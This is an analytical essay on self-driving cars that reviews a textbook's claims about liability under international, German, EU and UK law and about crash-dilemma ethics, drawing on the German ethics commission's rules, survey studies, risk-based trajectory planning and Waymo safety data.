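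Germany and four other countries proposed the 2014 amendment, whose English text is in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad. It added a paragraph to Article 8 on systems that influence how a vehicle drives. These systems are compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet international technical standards, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment kept the requirement for a driver and does not mention liability. It took effect on 23 March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, so the textbook's dates are right.

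Article 34 bis later relaxed the driver requirement. Eight governments proposed it in *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). While an automated system is driving, the vehicle counts as having a driver if the system complies with technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the territory where those rules are in force, so a country does not have to admit driverless cars just because its neighbour does. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, and does not address liability either.

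A weaker version of the textbook's claim is defensible. The 2014 amendment made it easier for countries to allow automated driving, and without such cars there would be no liability to shift. But the treaty had not prevented states from making manufacturers pay, and the amendment did not require them to do so.

### What German and EU law did

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover level 3 cars and in 2021 to cover level 4 cars, and kept the keeper's strict liability both times. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider this a strength because it protects victims without gaps. Whoever activates the automated function in a level 3 car still counts as the driver, as the German automobile club ACE (2023) pointed out. The driver may turn his attention away from the road, but he must take over without delay when the system asks, or when he ought to notice that the conditions for using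 it no longer hold.

For level 4 cars, Germany's 2021 act introduced the "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre. A victim who sues the supervisor has to prove negligence, which is presumed when the victim sues a driver. The keeper took on new duties, such as checking the car each day before it sets out. Taylor Wessing's *Insurance law aspects of autonomously driven vehicles* adds that the 2021 bill required the keeper to insure the supervisor too. For automated driving, the most a keeper can owe for injuries doubled to €10 million. The owner's potential liability grew in Germany, although the textbook describes liability as moving away from the owner.

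The motor insurer first pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, these claims often fail because the software is complex and the insurer has limited access to the data, so it cannot prove a specific breach of duty. The cost then stays with the insurer and, through premiums, with keepers. The shift that the ethics commission called for therefore depends largely on what insurers can prove.

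The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 deals with this problem directly. It defines software as a product, which German lawyers had long disputed. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets more help:

- Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
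- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The passenger in the example could argue that a car that drives into a clearly visible vehicle has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to explain its own software rather than wait for her to do so. The number of mandatory safety rules is also growing. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Where such rules become binding, a manufacturer that breaks them will find it harder to deny a defect.

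Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week, according to a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new act applies from 9 December and expressly covers AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so a car sold in 2025 that crashes in 2027 will normally fall under the old rules.

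### Fines, and the British approach

Compensation is separate from punishment. Bartneck and colleagues leave open what sanctions there will be, but call corporate liability "a key solution". The amounts they give as fines against Volkswagen and Bank of America seem to include other costs. Chapter 6 gives a sum similar to the Volkswagen figure, about $30 billion by 2017, as the total cost of the scandal, including buying back cars. Bank of America's total included about $7 billion in relief for consumers, such as homeowners struggling with their mortgages.

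A fine also normally goes to the state, so the injured passenger would get nothing from it. Fines can still be useful against a company that treats compensation as a routine business cost. But they usually punish someone for breaking a rule, so they don't solve the problem of harm without fault, which the authors introduced strict liability to address.

The United Kingdom handles payment and punishment in separate laws. Under a 2018 act, passed some months before the book sprint, the motor insurer compensates the victims when an insured self-driving car causes a crash, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds the sanctions. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this company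 or withdraw its authorisation, and a company that hides safety information commits a crime. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drove itself, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. The British system is closer than German law to what Bartneck and his co-authors had in mind. In 2025 the government said it did not expect to bring the full scheme into force until the second half of 2027.

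## What should a self-driving car do when a crash cannot be avoided?

Chapter 10 gives more space to what the software should do just before a crash, when every option will hurt somebody, than to the liability rules that decide who pays afterwards. Should a car swerve away from four people if it will then hit one? Does it matter if some of them are children, or if one is crossing on a red light?

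Bartneck and colleagues are cautious about these trolley cases. They report the view that such crashes will be quite rare because they require such narrow conditions, and they stress that current cars make no trolley calculations. According to the book, the cars try to avoid all obstacles without identifying them, though some take size into account. That was doubtful even in 2019, since the software in Uber's test car did try to classify Elaine Herzberg before the car hit her. They also point out that a real car would face different probabilities of injuring different people, rather than a choice between certain deaths.

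Bartneck and his co-authors say that a car must not select victims by personal characteristics such as age or gender, but that a company may program it to reduce the total number of deaths and injuries. They add that in some situations it would be unethical not to do so.

Cars already detect how many passengers they carry, for the seat belt warning, and can exchange messages by radio. Bartneck and colleagues therefore suggest that two cars about to collide could negotiate, and that the one with more passengers might get priority. They compare this to the collision avoidance system in aircraft and leave society to decide whether it is desirable. The comparison is loose, because the aircraft system directs one plane to climb and the other to descend so that both escape, regardless of how many passengers each carries.

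### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Three of the BMVI Ethics Commission's rules deal with unavoidable crashes. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damaging a fence or hurting a dog if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew of exceptions, such as a crash that causes an oil spill from a road tanker or cuts off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

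Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but might not be culpable. A court can weigh the circumstances afterwards, but a programmer has to decide before knowing them. The commission wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from such crashes.

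Rule 9 bans choosing victims by personal features such as age, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which is weaker than the textbook's view that choosing not to reduce them can be unethical. The rule also forbids people who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who are not involved.

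A ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to conflict with permission to minimise their number. The commission and the textbook both try to reconcile the two by contrasting cars with a hijacked aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, struck the provision down in February 2006. According to the court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal government lacked the power to make such a law, and killing innocent passengers would also violate their right to life and their dignity. The state would treat them as "mere objects" of an operation to rescue others. The judges did not accept that the passengers were doomed anyway.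 Shooting at a plane with only the attackers on board would violate neither right, since the attackers caused the danger and could end it.

Bartneck and colleagues argue that a car's program is different because, unlike with the passengers on the plane, nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The program is an abstract guideline that reduces risk for everyone. They compare the remaining risk to that of vaccination, which harms a few people who are not known beforehand. Lütge drew the same distinction in his 2017 interview with TUM.

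This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the Aviation Security Act was also an abstract rule, and nobody knew who would be on board when parliament passed it. The passengers would be known only when a minister had to give the order, just as the pedestrians are known only when the car has to steer. The court also rejected the idea that people who board a plane presumably consent to its being shot down, calling it "an unrealistic fiction". The vaccination argument is closely related to that idea, though it appeals to people's interests before the event rather than to their consent. A better distinction may be that the soldiers would kill the passengers intentionally, while a program that lowers the expected number of injuries need not aim at anyone's death.

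### A million road users

The commission also used the vaccination argument to say that minimising the number of victims could be justified, but on the condition that the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". In the textbook, the condition is that the program "reduces the overall risk for all people affected by it", which could mean that each person's risk falls or only that the total does.

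Suppose a country has 1,000,000 road users and 100 unavoidable crashes a year. In each crash, the car must hit either a group of four or one person alone, and everyone it hits dies. A car that chooses at random kills 2.5 people per crash on average.

| | Car chooses at random | Car always hits the one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 250 on average | 100 |
| Each person's yearly risk, if everyone is equally likely to be in either position | 0.025% | 0.01% |
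| A cyclist's yearly risk, if the lone person is always one of 100,000 cyclists | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Everyone else's yearly risk in that case | about 0.022% | 0% |

If everyone is equally likely to be in either position, the rule lowers everyone's risk of dying, so even the people it will kill would have had good reason to accept it beforehand, as with a vaccine. If the lone person is always a cyclist, the rule still saves 150 lives a year but doubles each cyclist's risk. Cyclists then have no self-interested reason to accept it, so the vaccination argument fails for them, even though nobody knows which of them will die. A vaccine that harmed only people with a known allergy would raise the same objection, and doctors would exempt those people.

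Read literally, "in equal measure" is too strict, because it would rule out seat belt laws, which do nothing for pedestrians. A more reasonable condition is that the rule must not increase anyone's risk, which is enough to protect the cyclists. This condition also counts against letting cars negotiate by number of passengers, since people who usually drive alone would lose most of the time.

The commission was also less settled than the textbook suggests. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but thought the answer might be different if several lives were already in imminent danger and the only aim was to save as many as possible. An example might be a car with failed brakes heading into a crowd, where steering changes only how many people it hits. The members could not agree on these cases and recommended further study. The hijacked plane is arguably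 one of them, since the passengers and the people on the ground are all already in danger, yet the court refused to decide that case by the number of lives that could be saved.

### The people inside the car

Bartneck and colleagues say that a car should neither save its driver unconditionally nor put the driver last, and ask "who would want to buy such a car?" They cite the German code for this position, but the commission reasoned instead that a duty to sacrifice one's own life for others would be incompatible with human dignity. In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road can avoid a group of children only by driving over a cliff. A human driver may choose to die, but a programmer who makes that choice takes it away from the driver. In the interview, Lütge said of a similar case that the car should brake as hard as it can.

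The two reasons can lead to different rules. If buyers became willing to ride in cars that might sacrifice them, only the commission's reason would still apply.

The best-known evidence on buyers comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. It reports six online surveys with 1,928 US participants in total. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers and one that minimises casualties. The median ratings were 50 and 19 out of 100, respectively.

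People wanted others to drive the self-sacrificing car but did not want it themselves. Participants also disliked regulation, the usual remedy for such a problem. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

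These were hypothetical purchases by paid online participants, and every death in the scenarios was certain. People may be more generous when they face only risks. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people ordinary traffic situations in which a car's manoeuvre shifts risk from one road user to another. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others.

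### What the public prefers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw 13 unavoidable crashes per session and chose between two outcomes for each. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

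The players most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, which agrees with rule 7, and more lives over fewer, which supports the programming that rule 9 permits. They also strongly preferred sparing the young over the old, which conflicts with rule 9. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones, though this preference was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries. The players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

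Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash when a car first kills a child under a rule that gives children no priority, but they do not argue that governments must follow these preferences. The players chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. The game offered only two outcomes, with no option to treat both groups alike, so it could not measure support for rule 9. Even a large majority would not be a good argument against a rule that exists partly to protect the people whom majorities value less.

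### From trolley cases to risk

Awad and colleagues reject the complaint that trolley cases are too rare to matter. They argue that people need to agree beforehand on how the car should handle even a rare dilemma. Their argument is limited but correct, since the software will do something in any case.

The more serious objection is that trolley cases misdescribe the decision. Geisslinger, Poszler, Lütge and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a trolley case has only two options and certain deaths, while a car chooses from a continuous range of paths with uncertain results. A trolley case also often leaves out how the danger arose. They suggest looking instead at how a car distributes risk in ordinary traffic, which it does on every trip. For example, a car driving between a cyclist and a truck shifts risk to the cyclist if it moves away from the truck, and to its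 own passengers if it moves back.

For each possible path, their method calculates a risk for each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses physical facts such as speed, mass and the angle of impact, and leaves out age and sex. Geisslinger and colleagues then consider three principles for choosing a path:

- Minimising total risk ignores how the risk is spread, so one person might bear nearly all of it.
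- Minimising the differences between people's risks can prefer two certain deaths to a 1% chance of a slight injury to one person, because the two people who die are at equal risk.
- Minimising the worst possible harm ignores probability. It would let a whole group suffer near-maximal harm for certain rather than accept a 1% chance of one death.

Each principle fails on its own, so the method adds up all three with adjustable weights, and the car takes the path with the lowest sum. In the trolley case, the second and third principles rate one death and five deaths equally, so any positive weight on total risk makes the car hit the one person. If each of the five would suffer a harm of only 0.2, total risk is tied, and the other two principles favour injuring the five over killing the one.

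Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an extended version in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while the car's own risk was similar or slightly higher. For people outside the car taken together, the harm in the simulated crashes was similar under both planners, though there were few crashes to compare.

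The extended version also includes an answer to the textbook's question about the red light. It gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk to someone who breaks traffic rules. The simulation did not test this part because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

This work clearly improves on the textbook, because it applies to all driving and makes the trade-offs explicit. Choosing the weights is still a moral question. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their test only as an example, and they leave the real values to a social consensus. The method also compares people within one traffic situation, while the commission's condition concerns each person's risk over many situations, so a planner could make a defensible choice every time and still leave cyclists with most of the risk over a year.

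### The case for permitting AVs

The textbook's case for permitting self-driving cars depends on their potential to prevent crashes, not on dilemmas. It cites an estimate that human mistakes are the chief cause of 90–95% of crashes, and raises the question of whether society might be obliged to permit vehicles that could avoid such crashes. But the estimate covers only human drivers' mistakes, so it does not show that software would have done better in the same situations. It also leaves out crashes that software would cause and people would avoid, perhaps including the one in Tempe.

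Actual driving is better evidence. Bartneck and colleagues cite a 2016 suggestion by the research organisation RAND that AVs would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to prove they are safe. US drivers average about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to about three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of none. RAND researchers later argued for deploying AVs as soon as possible anyway, to save lives.

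Waymo has now nearly reached that distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the same reduction at 82%, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. These results do not meet RAND's test, which concerns only deaths, and Waymo's figures for the most severe crashes combine deaths with serious injuries.

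An earlier update by Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles, reports 93% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 84% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is weak evidence of theirs.

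A 68% reduction is well below 90–95%, though human drivers who hit a Waymo car may be at fault in some of the remaining crashes. The reduction is still strong evidence that these vehicles, in these cities, cause less harm than human drivers, as the commission's second rule requires. That supports the general case for AVs but does not test any rule for dilemmas, since injuries to cyclists could fall by 84% even if the software always steered towards the cyclist in the few crashes it could not avoid.
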